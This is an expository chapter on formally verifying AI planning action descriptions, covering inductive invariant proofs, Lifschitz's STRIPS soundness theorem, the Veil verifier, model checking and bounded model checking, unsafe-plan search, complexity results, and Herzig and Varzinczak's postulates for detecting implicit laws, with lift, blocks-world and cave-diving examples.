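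Adding I[a] to the precondition of a will always close the obligation for a, but it may also block useful actions. With atFloor in the precondition of "open", no plan can open the doors of a stuck lift to let people out. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) therefore treat repair as an optimisation problem, which they call planning task shielding. They give a planner the flawed state as its goal, and if it finds a plan, they look for the smallest number of changes to the actions that makes the goal unreachable. This method would not change the correct lift, since no plan reaches a state that violates P.

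### Lifschitz's soundness theorem

An invariant proof checks the description against a constraint. It does not show whether the description is true of the lift itself, and for STRIPS descriptions this was long unclear. Fikes and Nilsson call their original answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and credit Vladimir Lifschitz with publishing a satisfactory semantics in 1987.

Early STRIPS described a state by a world model, which was a set of logical formulas. An operator, as STRIPS calls an action's formal description, removed the formulas on its delete list from this set and added those on its add list. Lifschitz compared the operators with what the actions actually do. For him, an action is a partial function f from states of the world to states of the world, undefined where the action is impossible. An operator is sound for f if the following holds in every state s that satisfies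 its precondition:

- f is defined in s;
- every atom (a single fact, such as atFloor) that is true in s and not on the delete list is still true in f(s);
- every formula on the add list is true in f(s);
- every non-atomic formula on the add list is true in all states.

The theorem has three further assumptions: the initial world model is true in the initial state, any non-atomic formula in it is true in all states, and every operator is sound. Then, for any plan that the operators permit, the corresponding real actions can be performed in sequence, and the world model that STRIPS computes is true in the resulting state.

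The proof is again by induction, and shows that the world model remains true after each step. If the current model is true and entails the operator's precondition, the real state satisfies that precondition, so f is defined. Every formula in the new model is then true, because it is either a new formula, which the third condition makes true, an old atom, which the second condition keeps true, or a non-atomic formula that is true in every state. Whoever writes the operators can therefore check each one separately, without thinking about plans.

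Non-atomic formulas get this special treatment because inertia can keep them in the model after they become false. Suppose the lift's world model contains the formula ¬moving. "Start" adds moving and deletes atFloor, but if its delete list omits ¬moving, the new model contains both moving and ¬moving. Every formula follows from a contradiction, so from then on every precondition counts as satisfied. Adding ¬moving to the delete list does not solve the problem, because the model might also contain "¬moving or doorOpen", which becomes false when the lift starts with its door closed. An author can list every atom that an action might falsify, but not every non-atomic formula, because there are infinitely many. Lifschitz therefore admits a non-atomic formula only if it never becomes false.

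A sound description can describe an unsafe system. Suppose the "open" operator for a lift door has no precondition, so it applies even while the lift is moving. If the real door does open while the lift is moving, the operator can be sound, even though the lift is dangerous. If the real door cannot open then, the operator is unsound, because f is undefined in a state where the operator applies.

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) proved a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step of a formal proof. They allow only atoms in effects, so they do not need Lifschitz's fourth condition. But they allow negation in preconditions, where any fact absent from the model counts as false. Soundness therefore depends on which atoms are false as well as which are true, and it needs two more conditions: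 an atom that is false and not on the add list must stay false, and an atom on the delete list but not the add list must become false.

Their Isabelle file, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, proves the general theorem by induction over the plan, then applies it to PDDL and shows that every well-formed PDDL action is a sound operator. In this second result, f is the function that PDDL's own rules define, so the result checks their formal definition of PDDL. But for a particular lift, f is whatever the motor and the doors do, and an engineer still has to show that the operators are sound for it.

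### Proofs for any number of objects

PDDL actions usually have parameters, and the same description has to serve for three blocks or three thousand. Regression can be applied once to the action with its parameters left as variables. Foo and colleagues give the action stack(X, Y) the precondition that X is on the table and both blocks are clear. It adds on(X, Y), and deletes "X is on the table" and "Y is clear". Take the constraint that no block is on itself, ∀x ¬on(x, x). After the action, on(u, v) is true if it was true before or if u = X and v = Y, so the regressed constraint is

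∀x ¬on(x, x) ∧ X ≠ Y.

The first half is the induction hypothesis. The second half does not follow from anything in the precondition. Under the semantics of Abdulaziz and Lammich, arguments only need to have the right types, so stack(b, b) is legal and leaves block b resting on itself. Foo and colleagues avoid this problem with a convention that different variables stand for different objects. The failed obligation also shows that the problem can be repaired by adding X ≠ Y to the precondition.

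A logistics domain has the constraint that no truck is in two places. Its action drive(t, x, y) requires truck t to be at x, deletes that fact, and adds that t is at y. Other trucks do not move. Before the action, t is at x by the precondition and nowhere else by the induction hypothesis. After the deletion it is nowhere, and after the addition it is only at y. This argument holds for any number of trucks and places. Without the precondition it fails, because t may have been at some third place, where it would remain while also being at y.

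Constraints of this form need only a finite check. Suppose a constraint reads "for all x₁, …, xₖ, φ", the action has m parameters, and φ, the precondition and the effects contain no further quantifiers. If the action can break the constraint in some state, however large, the violation involves at most k objects, and the action's arguments add at most m more. If we remove all other objects from that state, the constraint still holds before the action, because it held for every object, and the action still breaks it. So if there is no counterexample with up to k + m objects (plus any that the description mentions by name), there is none at any size. Six objects are enough for the trucks. The argument does not extend to a constraint such as "every block is on the table or on some block", since removing objects may remove the block that another one stands on.

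Rintanen, in *Schematic Invariants by Reduction to Ground Invariants*, also replaces reasoning about variables with a smaller problem about particular objects. He does this for speed, because algorithms that manipulate actions with variables are complex and become slow when a description has many of them.

The situation calculus, the logic in which McCarthy and Hayes stated the frame problem, has the same method in a more general form. A situation s is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is that history followed by a. In Reiter's solution to the frame problem, each fluent F has a successor state axiom,

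F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)),

and regression replaces the left-hand side by the right-hand side. A state constraint is a claim about every executable situation. To prove one in full generality takes an induction axiom for situations, which is second-order because it quantifies over properties. After one use of this axiom, the remaining obligations are those for the initial situation and for an arbitrary action, and they are first-order.

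Lin and Reiter's *How to Progress a Database II* uses the situation calculus to explain what STRIPS computes. It had been unclear what adding and deleting facts meant when the database leaves some facts about the world open. On their account, STRIPS performs progression, which means it computes what is known after an action from what was known before it. Regression instead turns a question about the state after an action into one about the state before it.

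Fang and colleagues apply these ideas to planning programs, which are plans with loops, such as "while there are blocks above y, take one off". Such a program is supposed to work from infinitely many initial states. Proofs about loops normally need an invariant for each loop, but they identify a class of loops for which they can directly calculate the number of repetitions, and therefore the total effect. Whether a program in this class works is then decidable. They generated 182 candidate programs for 47 problems, each from two to five sample initial states. For 31 of the problems, at least one program fell into the decidable class, and each check took less than a second. Some programs that worked for the samples were wrong in general. On the problem Hall-A, the programs generated from two, three and four samples always ended but did not always reach the goal, and only the one generated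 from five was correct.

### Planners that guess invariants

Planners have looked for invariants automatically since the 1990s, mainly to speed up the search for plans. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2012) describes the common method, which is to guess a candidate, test whether it holds in the initial state, and test whether each action preserves it. If a test fails, the program replaces the candidate with a weaker formula, ideally one that takes account of why the test failed.

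A simple variant starts with many candidates and then only removes them. For the lift, the candidates are the twelve statements that are true initially and consist of either one literal or two literals joined by "or". Before any are removed, only the initial state satisfies all twelve, and only "start" and "open" are executable there.

| Action | Candidates that it breaks |
| --- | --- |
| start | still; at a floor; door open or still; door open or at a floor; still or at a floor |
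| open | door closed; door closed or moving; door closed or not at a floor |

Four candidates remain: R, P, Q, and the statement that the lift is never both moving and at a floor. A second round discards none of them, so their conjunction is inductive. It is true in exactly the three reachable states, and the program found Q without help.

On the faulty lift, "open" is now executable while the lift is moving. The second round shows that this breaks R and P, so only the other two statements remain. A designer who expected R in the output would know that something is wrong.

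Foo and colleagues draw their candidate constraints from the add and delete lists. Someone who writes an action that adds one fact and deletes another presumably thinks that the two cannot both be true. Applying this idea to "unstack" gives the sensible constraints that a block on another block is not on the table, and that a block with something on it is not clear. Applying it to the action that moves X from Y to Z also gives "Y and Z are not both clear". This is true of Y and Z just after the move, but as a general constraint it would allow only one clear block at a time, and their example state has two.

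If the author forgets the deletion in "unstack", that action no longer suggests any laws, but "stack" still suggests them, and the faulty "unstack" violates them. An error in one action can therefore show up as a conflict with laws suggested by another, unless the author makes the same mistake everywhere.

A proof may need invariants that planners do not look for. Helmert (2009), in *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, looks for groups of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. If a truck has 20 possible locations, a single variable with 20 values (or 21, if the truck can be nowhere) can replace 20 true-or-false fluents, which allow over a million combinations. R has this at-most-one form, but Q does not, because it requires at least one of two facts to be true.

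*Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning (Extended Paper)* (2019) notes that invariant synthesis is computationally hard and that guess-and-test methods often miss invariants. It proposes taking candidate invariants from the conditions under which a simplified version of a planning problem is faithful to the original. Some of the resulting invariants are too complex for standard synthesis methods to find. Actions that take time are harder still, because they can overlap. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) improves on an earlier algorithm that did well only in simple domains because its conditions on actions that might interfere with each other were too cautious. It breaks actions into instantaneous parts and considers whole actions only when necessary.

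### Veil: solvers first, then a proof assistant

For larger descriptions, people usually write the invariants themselves and have an SMT solver check the proof obligations. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether formulas involving, for example, arithmetic and functions can be true. *Veil* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues) combines such solvers with the proof assistant Lean. It is for distributed protocols, in which several computers coordinate by sending messages, but its input has the same parts as an action description: a state, actions with preconditions and effects, and properties to prove.

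Their running example is the Suzuki–Kasami protocol, in which computers (nodes) pass around a token, and only the node that has it may enter a "critical section", for instance to write to a shared file. The main property, mutex, is that at most one node is in the critical section. The specification has five actions and nine further invariants, which serve the same purpose as Q in the lift example. A single command generates 60 obligations, one for each of the ten properties in the initial state and one for each combination of property and action. The solver proves each within Veil's default limit of five seconds per query.

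The action "enter" shows why mutex needs the others. It requires node n to have the token and to have made a request, and it puts n into the critical section. Regressed through "enter", mutex becomes

(crit(N) ∨ N = n) ∧ (crit(M) ∨ M = n) → N = M.

This does not follow from mutex alone, because some other node might already be in the critical section without the token. Two of the further invariants are that any node in the critical section has the token and that at most one node has it. N and M must then both have the token, whether they were in the critical section before or are n itself, so they are the same node. Pîrlea and colleagues also give this proof by hand in Lean, using only these two invariants.

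When the solver finds a counterexample, Veil tries to shrink it, first by reducing the number of objects and then by reducing the number of facts that hold among them. Pîrlea and colleagues found this crucial for making counterexamples understandable. If the solver stops without an answer, the user can do part of the proof in Lean, for example by splitting it into cases, and then call the solver again on the rest.

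An obligation also holds trivially if the action's precondition can never be true. Veil therefore lets the user ask for evidence that a particular behaviour is possible, such as a run in which a node requests the token, enters the critical section and leaves it, twice over.

Pîrlea and colleagues tested Veil on 16 protocols with a total of 85 actions and 185 invariants. Veil verified all 16 protocols automatically, 12 of them in under 10 seconds each and another two in under 15. Ivy, an established tool for the same task, exceeded the 300-second time limit on two. These times exclude finding the invariants, which people had done beforehand.

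Effectively propositional logic is a fragment of first-order logic in which solvers can always reach an answer, for much the same reason that six objects are enough for the trucks. Four of the 16 protocols lie outside this fragment, where solvers rely on heuristics. Veil proved all four, including the two variants of the Paxos protocol on which Ivy timed out. Solver settings can greatly affect how long such proofs take. For Suzuki–Kasami, Pîrlea and colleagues switched off an option that Veil normally uses, because the proof took about 120 seconds with it on.

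For each action, Veil generates a Lean proof that the action's weakest precondition agrees with its definition as a relation between states (provided no assertion inside the action fails). This removes the translation from actions into proof obligations as a source of error. By default, however, Lean accepts the solver's result on an obligation without checking a proof, so a bug in the solver could cause Lean to accept a false invariant. Proofs that the user writes in Lean do not have this weakness.

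The solvers cannot prove every invariant. Several invariants of Rabia, a protocol that runs in numbered phases, require induction over the phases. Rabia's designers had checked the simpler invariants in Ivy, copied them into the proof assistant Rocq as unproved assumptions, and used them to prove the rest. When Pîrlea and colleagues moved both parts of the proof into Veil, Lean rejected a step that Rocq had accepted, because one of the invariants in Rocq differed from the one checked in Ivy.

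## Checking reachable states and temporal properties by exhaustive search

When an inductive proof fails, the modeller has to work out whether the agent can ever reach the counterexample state. A model checker instead starts from the initial state and computes all its successors, then all of theirs, storing each state so that it expands none twice. When it finds no new states, it has explored every reachable state and tested the property in each. If the property fails in some state, the checker returns the sequence of actions that led there.

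For the correct lift, the search ends after three states. This proves R (the door is never open while the lift is moving) and P (an open door implies atFloor) without the helper property Q that the induction needed for P. In the faulty lift, where "open" lacks its precondition, the checker finds a moving lift with an open door and returns the path "start, open".

The result of an exhaustive search is narrower than a proof by induction because it covers only one initial state and one fixed set of objects. For example, verifying a property with three trucks does not by itself prove that it holds with four.

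### Dead ends and temporal properties

Deleting "arrive" from the correct lift description leaves the lift stuck after "start", but R and P remain true in every reachable state. The induction proofs still hold, because deleting an action only removes a proof obligation. A description with no actions preserves every property that is true initially, so safety proofs cannot reveal a missing action.

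A model checker can search separately for deadlocks, which are reachable states with no arrow leading out. For this lift, it returns the path "start". But an agent can be stuck without being deadlocked. If the lift also has a bell, whose action "ring" is always executable and changes nothing, every state has an arrow leading out, but a moving lift still never stops.

Temporal logic can express what is wrong with both versions. Its formulas are about paths through the graph as well as single states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes claims about every run, using G for "always" and F for "eventually". Computation tree logic (CTL) can also claim that a suitable path exists. It writes AG for "in every reachable state" and EF for "some path leads to a state where". Let "boarding" mean that the door is open at a floor:

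| Property | Correct lift | Without "arrive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG R: the door is never open while the lift is moving | holds | holds |
| EF boarding: boarding is possible at some point | holds | holds |
| AG EF boarding: boarding always remains possible | holds | fails |
| GF boarding: on every infinite run, boarding happens again and again | fails | holds |

EF boarding misses the fault because the agent can open the door before it starts the lift. GF boarding is misleading in both columns. It fails for the correct lift because "start, arrive" can repeat forever without anyone opening the door. It holds for the broken lift because LTL is usually defined over infinite runs, and a run that gets stuck after "start" is finite, so it is ignored. A check for deadlocks should therefore come before any LTL property. If a planner chooses the actions, AG EF is usually more useful, since a good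 path only has to exist.

Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues (2026), in *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with PROB*, describe a current tool for such checks. ProB accepts a transition system written as a Prolog program. The lift takes seven lines:

```
start(lift(closed,still,floor)).
trans(start,  lift(closed,still,_), lift(closed,moving,between)).
trans(arrive, lift(D,moving,_),     lift(D,still,floor)).
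trans(open,   lift(_,still,F),      lift(open,still,F)).
trans(close,  lift(open,M,F),       lift(closed,M,F)).
prop(lift(open,moving,_), unsafe).
prop(lift(open,_,between), unsafe).
```

An underscore stands for any value, and the last two lines mark violations of R and P as unsafe. This format has no inertia, so the author has to copy each unchanged value from the old state to the new one, as here with D, M and F. A copying mistake becomes an unintended effect.

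Gruteser and colleagues model a crossing with one light for pedestrians and one for cars, where either light may change only while the other is red. ProB explores six states and seven transitions (including an artificial starting node and the step out of it) and finds no deadlock and no unsafe state. The model violates the LTL property that the cars' light is always eventually green, because the pedestrian light can switch back and forth forever. It satisfies the CTL property that some path leads to green for the cars. The LTL failure may not matter if a fixed program controls the lights, since a check that includes the program may show that the bad run never occurs.

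### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent, AI software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during two experiments in May 1999, deadlocked in flight. Early in the software's development, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had checked its design with the model checker Spin, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They had to simplify the prototype's Lisp code and translate it by hand into Spin's input language. Spin found five concurrency errors, which are errors in how processes running at the same time interact, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. According to Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, the modelling took a month and a half and the checking took less than a week.

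Visser, Havelund and colleagues report in *Model Checking Programs* that several of the errors were programming mistakes rather than design errors. For example, programmers had forgotten to enclose code in critical sections, which stop other processes from interfering until the code has finished. One of the omissions Spin had found was later repeated in a sibling module, where it caused a deadlock in flight 60,000 miles from Earth.

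The model checker had found this type of mistake before the flight, but its result did not apply to code outside the model. A check of the planner's action description would not have found this one either, because a description can be free of dead ends even when the software that carries out the plans has them.

### Bounded model checking with answer sets

A full search has to store every reachable state. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of limited length k, and uses a solver to find them. Answer set programming suits this task because it can express effects and inertia directly. If S numbers the points in time, part of the lift becomes:

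```
1 { occurs(A,S) : action(A) } 1 :- state(S).
holds(doorOpen,S+1) :- occurs(open,S).
:- occurs(open,S), holds(moving,S).
holds(F,S+1)  :- holds(F,S),  not -holds(F,S+1), state(S).
-holds(F,S+1) :- -holds(F,S), not holds(F,S+1),  state(S).
```

The program chooses exactly one action at each time. The next line gives the effect of "open", and the rule without a head forbids "open" while the lift is moving. The last two lines express inertia for true and false fluents, where a minus sign means "false". Each answer set of the complete program represents one execution. Ji proves that a translation of causal descriptions into answer set programs represents exactly the executions of the chosen length.

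To search for a violation of R, the modeller adds the requirement that the door be open while the lift is moving at some time up to k. For the faulty lift, the solver finds no answer set with k = 1 and finds "start, open" with k = 2.

Only an infinite run can violate an "eventually" property, because after a finite run the event could still happen. In a finite graph, a path that ends in a loop can represent such a run. Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2015), in *Achieving completeness in the verification of action theories by Bounded Model Checking*, give the example of a system that delivers mail to two employees, a and b. In every round it checks the mailboxes, then makes one delivery or waits. The property is that if there is mail for a, the system eventually delivers it. The solver finds a violating loop in which new mail for b arrives in every round and the system delivers it,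 but never delivers a's mail.

If the solver finds no counterexample of length k, there may still be a longer one. Standard bounded model checking can keep increasing k forever without proving the property. The earlier method in *Reasoning about Actions with Temporal Answer Sets* (2011) had the same limitation. Considering only paths without repeated states would make the search finite, because a finite graph has finitely many such paths, but it can miss counterexamples. For example, the sequence "start, arrive, open" refutes the false claim that the lift's door never opens once the lift has moved, but this path passes through the initial state twice. Without that repetition, a path can visit the moving lift or the open lift, but not both.

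Giordano and colleagues solve this by pairing each state of the world with a record of how much of the violation has already happened and what is still outstanding. The initial state before the lift has moved and the same state afterwards are then different nodes. This larger graph is called a product automaton, and some of its nodes are marked as accepting. A run violates the property exactly when it visits accepting nodes infinitely often. Starting with k = 0, the procedure is:

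1. Look for a path of k steps with no repeated node. If there is none, stop: the property holds.
2. Look for such a path whose last node has an arrow back to an earlier one, with an accepting node in the loop. If there is one, return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, increase k by one and repeat.

If step 1 finds no path of k steps without repeated nodes, and no counterexample has been found, the property is proved. A longer path without repeated nodes cannot exist, because its first k steps would have passed the test. Paths with repeated nodes need no separate check, because if any run violates the property, there is also a violating loop at the end of a path without repeated nodes. Giordano and colleagues changed the mail system so that a delivery to one employee gives priority to the other if mail is waiting. The procedure then ran out of paths after 15 steps, which proved that the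 system eventually delivers a's mail.

Such a proof can require a very large k. With ten light bulbs and a switch for each, ten flips are enough to reach any configuration. But a path can pass through all 1,024 configurations without repeating one, so the search must continue to 1,023 flips. Giordano and colleagues found that searching for the longest such path was feasible only in tightly constrained domains. With a round-robin rule that fixed which mailbox came next, they could complete the search for at most six mailboxes, which took 162 seconds. By contrast, finding an example run took 183 seconds with 20 mailboxes, while their older method took over an hour with 15.

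Extra preconditions can shorten these paths considerably. In another of their examples, an agent disarms a bomb by dunking suspicious packages in a toilet, which may clog and then need flushing. They proved that once the agent knows a package is disarmed, it never loses that knowledge. With five packages, finding the bound took 366 seconds, but only 4.4 seconds after they forbade the agent to dunk disarmed packages or flush a toilet it knew to be clear. The faster proof covers only agents that obey these restrictions.

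### Searching for an unsafe plan

A model checker may return a path to a bad state even though no planner would take that path. Shrinah and Eder therefore use a model checker or a planner to search for a plan that reaches the goal g and violates the safety property p on the way.

For the model checker, they replace p with the property

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

so a counterexample has to violate p at some point and reach g at some point. They also add ¬g to the precondition of every action, which ends each run at the goal. For the planner, they use PDDL3, a version of the planning language that can place conditions on the whole course of a plan. The planner keeps its original goal, and the violation of p becomes a further condition that the plan must meet. If an exhaustive search finds no such plan, every plan for that goal is safe.

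The main example is a planning domain about cave diving. Each swim and each photo uses up one oxygen tank, and a diver drowns if left without a full tank anywhere underwater except the entrance. The goal is to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface.

| What the search looks for | What it finds |
| --- | --- |
| a drowned diver | the diver swims in with one tank |
| a photo and a drowned diver | the diver swims in with two tanks and takes the photo |
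| the full goal and a drowned diver, with actions allowed after the goal | the diver completes the dive, goes back in and drowns |
| the full goal and a drowned diver, stopping at the goal | nothing |

The last row proves that every plan for the full goal is safe, but not plans for other goals. If a user requests a photo and forgets to mention surfacing, the plan in the second row is valid. Shrinah and Eder exclude it because goals in this domain always include surfacing. They suggest checking each goal separately when there are few goals. If users can set new goals, extra preconditions could prevent the diver from swimming in without enough oxygen to return.

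Shrinah and Eder make a similar objection to an earlier use of Spin on a planner's model. The requirement was that every plan schedule five data-producing activities, although the buffer could hold only four blocks of data. Spin returned a schedule in which both activities that empty the buffer came first, when there was nothing to remove. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, leaving no room for a fifth. They argue that a planner whose goal is to schedule all five would discard this sequence. That is true if the planner works out the whole schedule before acting, but an agent that has already used both emptying activities while pursuing an earlier goal would be stuck.

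Their result also applies only to planners that never return redundant plans, which are plans that would still reach the goal with some actions removed. Ending runs at the goal does not remove every redundant plan from the model checker's output. If the faulty lift is moving and only has to reach a floor, the search returns "open, arrive", although "arrive" alone would be enough. The modeller therefore still has to check each counterexample for unnecessary steps. If the search finds no counterexample, this check isn't needed, because the search has ruled out redundant plans too.

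### How hard the search is

Ji gives the worst-case complexity of the basic questions about a finite description in which all objects are listed:

| Question | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Is this a transition? | polynomial time |
| Does this action have any successor in this state? | NP-complete |
| Can the agent reach a given condition within b steps? | NP-complete |
| Can the agent reach it in any number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |

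Checking a proposed transition is easy because the program only has to evaluate the laws in the two given states. Finding a successor can be hard because static laws may constrain many values at once. Suppose an action may give each of r fluents either value, and a static constraint requires the formula φ to be true. The action then has a successor exactly when some assignment satisfies φ. Deciding this is Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. PDDL descriptions without static laws avoid this difficulty because the planner can calculate the next state directly from the effects.

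Reachability within b steps is in NP if the path's length is polynomial in the size of the description, because a program can then check the path one transition at a time. Without a bound, the shortest path may have up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps for n true-or-false fluents. A search still needs little memory, because it stores only the current state, the next state and a step counter. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time. Ordinary STRIPS planning is already PSPACE-complete, so leaving out static laws does not make the worst case easier. Proving an invariant is just as hard, because it means showing that no violation is reachable.

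In practice, finding a short counterexample is often much easier than proving that none exists. Programs that store every state to save time also run out of memory. Shrinah and Eder sized their two test models to fit into 10 gigabytes, and each has 1,048,576 states, as many as 20 true-or-false fluents allow. Worst-case results do not predict how long a particular description will take to check, because its reachable part may be small, as with the lift.

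### Infinitely many objects

A warehouse keeps receiving new parcels, so no fixed list of objects covers them all. In the situation calculus, where descriptions can use full first-order logic, verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Zarrieß (2018), in *Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions*, restores decidability for some agent programs by using weaker logics. Even with these logics, verification can remain undecidable when an action affects objects it does not name, as when dropping a box also breaks the fragile things inside it.

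In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) keep first-order logic but limit how many facts can be true at once. Their example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. Infinitely many items may pass through, but at most k + 1 are there at any moment. They prove that verification is decidable for every description with such a bound and finitely many types of action.

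The proof relies on the laws treating unnamed objects alike. A warehouse with parcel 17 at the dock allows the same future actions as one with parcel 98 there, apart from the parcel's name. The algorithm merges states that differ only in this way, while tracking which objects stay from one step to the next. A finite pool of names is then enough, and the infinite graph shrinks to a finite one that satisfies the same temporal properties. One such property is that it always remains possible to ship every item in the warehouse. This holds in the example because the robot can ship whatever is at the dock, then move the desired item there and ship it. The method also works when the initial state is only partly known, because the bound leaves finitely many possible initial states, apart from the names.

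Verification under such a bound is EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm takes time exponential in the bound, and no algorithm can avoid exponential time in every case. A large warehouse may therefore be impractical to check even though the problem is decidable.

If the initial state is within a given bound, it is also decidable whether the description stays within that bound. De Giacomo and colleagues build a copy of the description that blocks all actions as soon as the next step could exceed the bound. The copy is bounded by construction, so the algorithm can check whether the block ever takes effect. An author can also impose a bound by forbidding any action that would exceed it, just as a phone with full memory cannot take another photo. That can create new dead ends, so De Giacomo and colleagues advise including actions that remove facts, such as deleting a photo.

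## Finding unintended laws that a consistent description implies

A model checker can find a bad state or a dead end in the transition system, but it may not reveal that states are missing, because it explores only the states the description allows. When the description is a set of logical axioms, laws that conflict in some state together imply that the state cannot exist.

Such axioms are usually tested for consistency, which Varzinczak (2006) considers too weak a test in *What Is a Good Domain Description?*. Consistency requires only one model, which may leave out most of what the description was meant to cover. In *Metatheory of actions*, Herzig and Varzinczak (2007) give four laws about a turkey: if it is walking, it is alive; teasing it makes it walk; nobody can tease it if it is dead; and one can always tease it. These laws are consistent, but the last two imply that the turkey is immortal.

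### Four kinds of law

Herzig and Varzinczak use propositional dynamic logic. In this logic, [a]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible execution of action a, and ⟨a⟩⊤ means that a is executable. If a is not executable, [a]ψ is true for every ψ, even for the contradiction ⊥. They divide a description into four sets of laws:

| Kind of law | Form | Example from the lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| static (S) | φ | ¬(doorOpen ∧ moving) |
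| effect (E) | φ → [a]ψ, with ψ consistent | [open]doorOpen |
| inexecutability (I) | φ → [a]⊥ | doorOpen ∨ moving → [start]⊥ |
| executability (X) | φ → ⟨a⟩⊤ | ¬doorOpen ∧ ¬moving → ⟨start⟩⊤ |

An inexecutability law is a precondition in negative form: it states when an action cannot be executed. In PDDL, a precondition also guarantees that the action is executable whenever the condition holds. Herzig and Varzinczak state executability in separate laws because someone writing a description may know only some of the conditions that determine whether an action is executable. In their example, a car with its key and a full tank will start if the battery is above 10 volts and will not start if it is below 8, but the laws do not determine whether it will start at 9.

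To handle inertia, the description also lists the literals that each action may make true. Here "open" may make only doorOpen true, so a lift that was moving before "open" is still moving afterwards.

### A lift that never moves

Suppose a description contains the static law R (the door is never open while the lift is moving), the effect law [open]doorOpen, and the law ⟨open⟩⊤, which means that "open" is always executable. If the lift is moving, there must then be a state after "open". In that state, the door is open by the effect law and the lift is still moving by inertia, but R forbids this combination. The lift therefore cannot be moving in any state, so the description implies ¬moving.

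A causal language might implicitly block "open" in the moving lift, but the executability law here rules that out. The description is still consistent, because the four assignments with a stationary lift satisfy every law. R also holds in all four, so a check of R would pass.

Now suppose the author also states that "start" and "close" are executable whenever their preconditions hold:

| Law | Assignments it removes | Number left |
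| --- | --- | --- |
| R | door open while moving | 6 |
| "open" is always executable | all others with a moving lift | 4 |
| "start" is executable if the lift is closed and still | closed and still | 2 |
| "close" is executable if the door is open | door open | 0 |

"Start" has to lead to a state where the lift is moving, but no such state is left, so the states where "start" should be executable disappear too. No state with a closed lift then remains for "close" to lead to. This makes the description inconsistent, although the laws for each action are consistent with R on their own. A consistency test detects the problem only after the author has added "close", whose laws are correct.

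### The postulates

Herzig and Varzinczak propose four postulates that would catch the mistake earlier. Tᵃ stands for the static laws S together with the effect laws Eᵃ, executability laws Xᵃ and inexecutability laws Iᵃ for action a. ⊨⇝ means "implies, given inertia", ⊨PDL means "implies in dynamic logic without inertia", and ⊨CPL means "implies in ordinary propositional logic".

- **PC, logical consistency:** Tᵃ ⊭⇝ ⊥.
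- **PS, no implicit static laws:** if Tᵃ ⊨⇝ φ, then S ⊨CPL φ.
- **PI, no implicit inexecutability laws:** if Tᵃ ⊨⇝ φ → [a]⊥, then S, Iᵃ ⊨PDL φ → [a]⊥.
- **PX, no implicit executability laws:** if Tᵃ ⊨⇝ φ → ⟨a⟩⊤, then S, Xᵃ ⊨PDL φ → ⟨a⟩⊤.

In PS, φ is a formula that mentions no action. The lift description violates PS because its laws for "open" imply ¬moving, which does not follow from R alone. PX follows from PS, so it needs no separate check. A description that satisfies all the postulates is called modular.

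One can test PS by building a graph whose nodes are all the assignments that satisfy the static laws and whose arrows are all the transitions that the effect laws, the inexecutability laws and inertia permit. PS holds exactly when the executability laws are true in this graph. The graph for the lift has six nodes. The lift is moving in two of them, and no "open" arrow leaves either one, so ⟨open⟩⊤ is false at both.

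Herzig and Varzinczak prove that a whole description has no implicit static laws exactly when the laws for each action have none. For the lift, "start" and "close" pass this check and "open" fails, which correctly identifies the action responsible. Because actions can be checked separately, someone who adds an action to a running agent without changing the static laws needs to check only the new action. Once PS holds for every action, the whole description is consistent exactly when its static laws are.

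They considered a similar postulate for effect laws but rejected it because an acceptable description can violate it. Suppose that nobody can shoot without a gun and that shooting a loaded gun kills the turkey. Then if the shooter has no gun or the gun is loaded, the turkey is dead after every execution of "shoot". The no-gun case holds trivially because "shoot" cannot be executed without a gun. The effect laws alone do not imply this combined law.

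### Computing the implicit static laws

Because the graph can be very large, the algorithm that Herzig and Varzinczak propose works on formulas instead. For an action a, it does the following:

1. Take an executability law φ → ⟨a⟩⊤ and a non-empty set of effect and inexecutability laws for a. Join the conditions of these laws into one formula φ′ and their effects into another, ψ′.
2. Compute the strongest clauses (literals joined by "or") that follow from the static laws together with ψ′, but not from the static laws alone.
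3. For each such clause χ, check whether a is unable to make any of its literals true, and whether φ, φ′ and ¬χ can all be true together under the static laws found so far. If both answers are yes, record the implicit static law ¬(φ ∧ φ′ ∧ ¬χ).
4. Go through all combinations, add the recorded laws to the static laws, and repeat until a round finds nothing new.

The clause χ has to be true after a. If a cannot make χ true, χ must have been true before a, so no state can exist in which a is executable, φ′ holds and χ is false.

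For "open", the executability law and the only effect law are both unconditional, so φ and φ′ are ⊤, and ψ′ is doorOpen. Together with R, this gives two new clauses, doorOpen and ¬moving. The algorithm skips doorOpen because "open" can make it true. "Open" cannot make ¬moving true, and a moving lift is compatible with R, so the algorithm records ¬moving. In the second round, a moving lift is no longer compatible with the static laws, and the algorithm stops.

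The algorithm always terminates, because there are finitely many candidate laws and it cannot record the same one twice. Its running time can be exponential for two reasons. An action with n effect and inexecutability laws has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of them, so ten laws give 1,023 sets, and computing the clauses in step 2 can also take exponential time. Herzig and Varzinczak expect most actions to have few laws, but they consider the time needed to compute the clauses harder to control. In first-order logic the consistency checks are undecidable in general, though excluding function symbols avoids this problem.

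### Deciding what to change

The algorithm cannot determine which law is wrong. The lift obviously has to move, so the author needs to change one of the laws that imply ¬moving. Each of these changes makes "open" satisfy PS:

| Change | Result of "open" in a moving lift |
| --- | --- |
| weaken the executability law to ¬moving → ⟨open⟩⊤ | the action is impossible |
| weaken the effect law to ¬moving → [open]doorOpen | nothing changes |
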